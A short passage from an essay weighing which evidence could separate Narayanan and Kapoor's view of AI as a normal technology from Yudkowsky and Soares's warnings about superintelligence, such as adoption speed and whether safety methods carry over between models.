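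Some of this evidence could arrive soon. Narayanan and Kapoor name the speed of adoption as a key measure, and researchers can test whether a safety method developed on one model still works on the next. A few more years without a catastrophe would be less informative. Narayanan and Kapoor expect such years because they think AI is a normal technology, and Yudkowsky and Soares could expect them too, as long as nobody has built a superintelligence.
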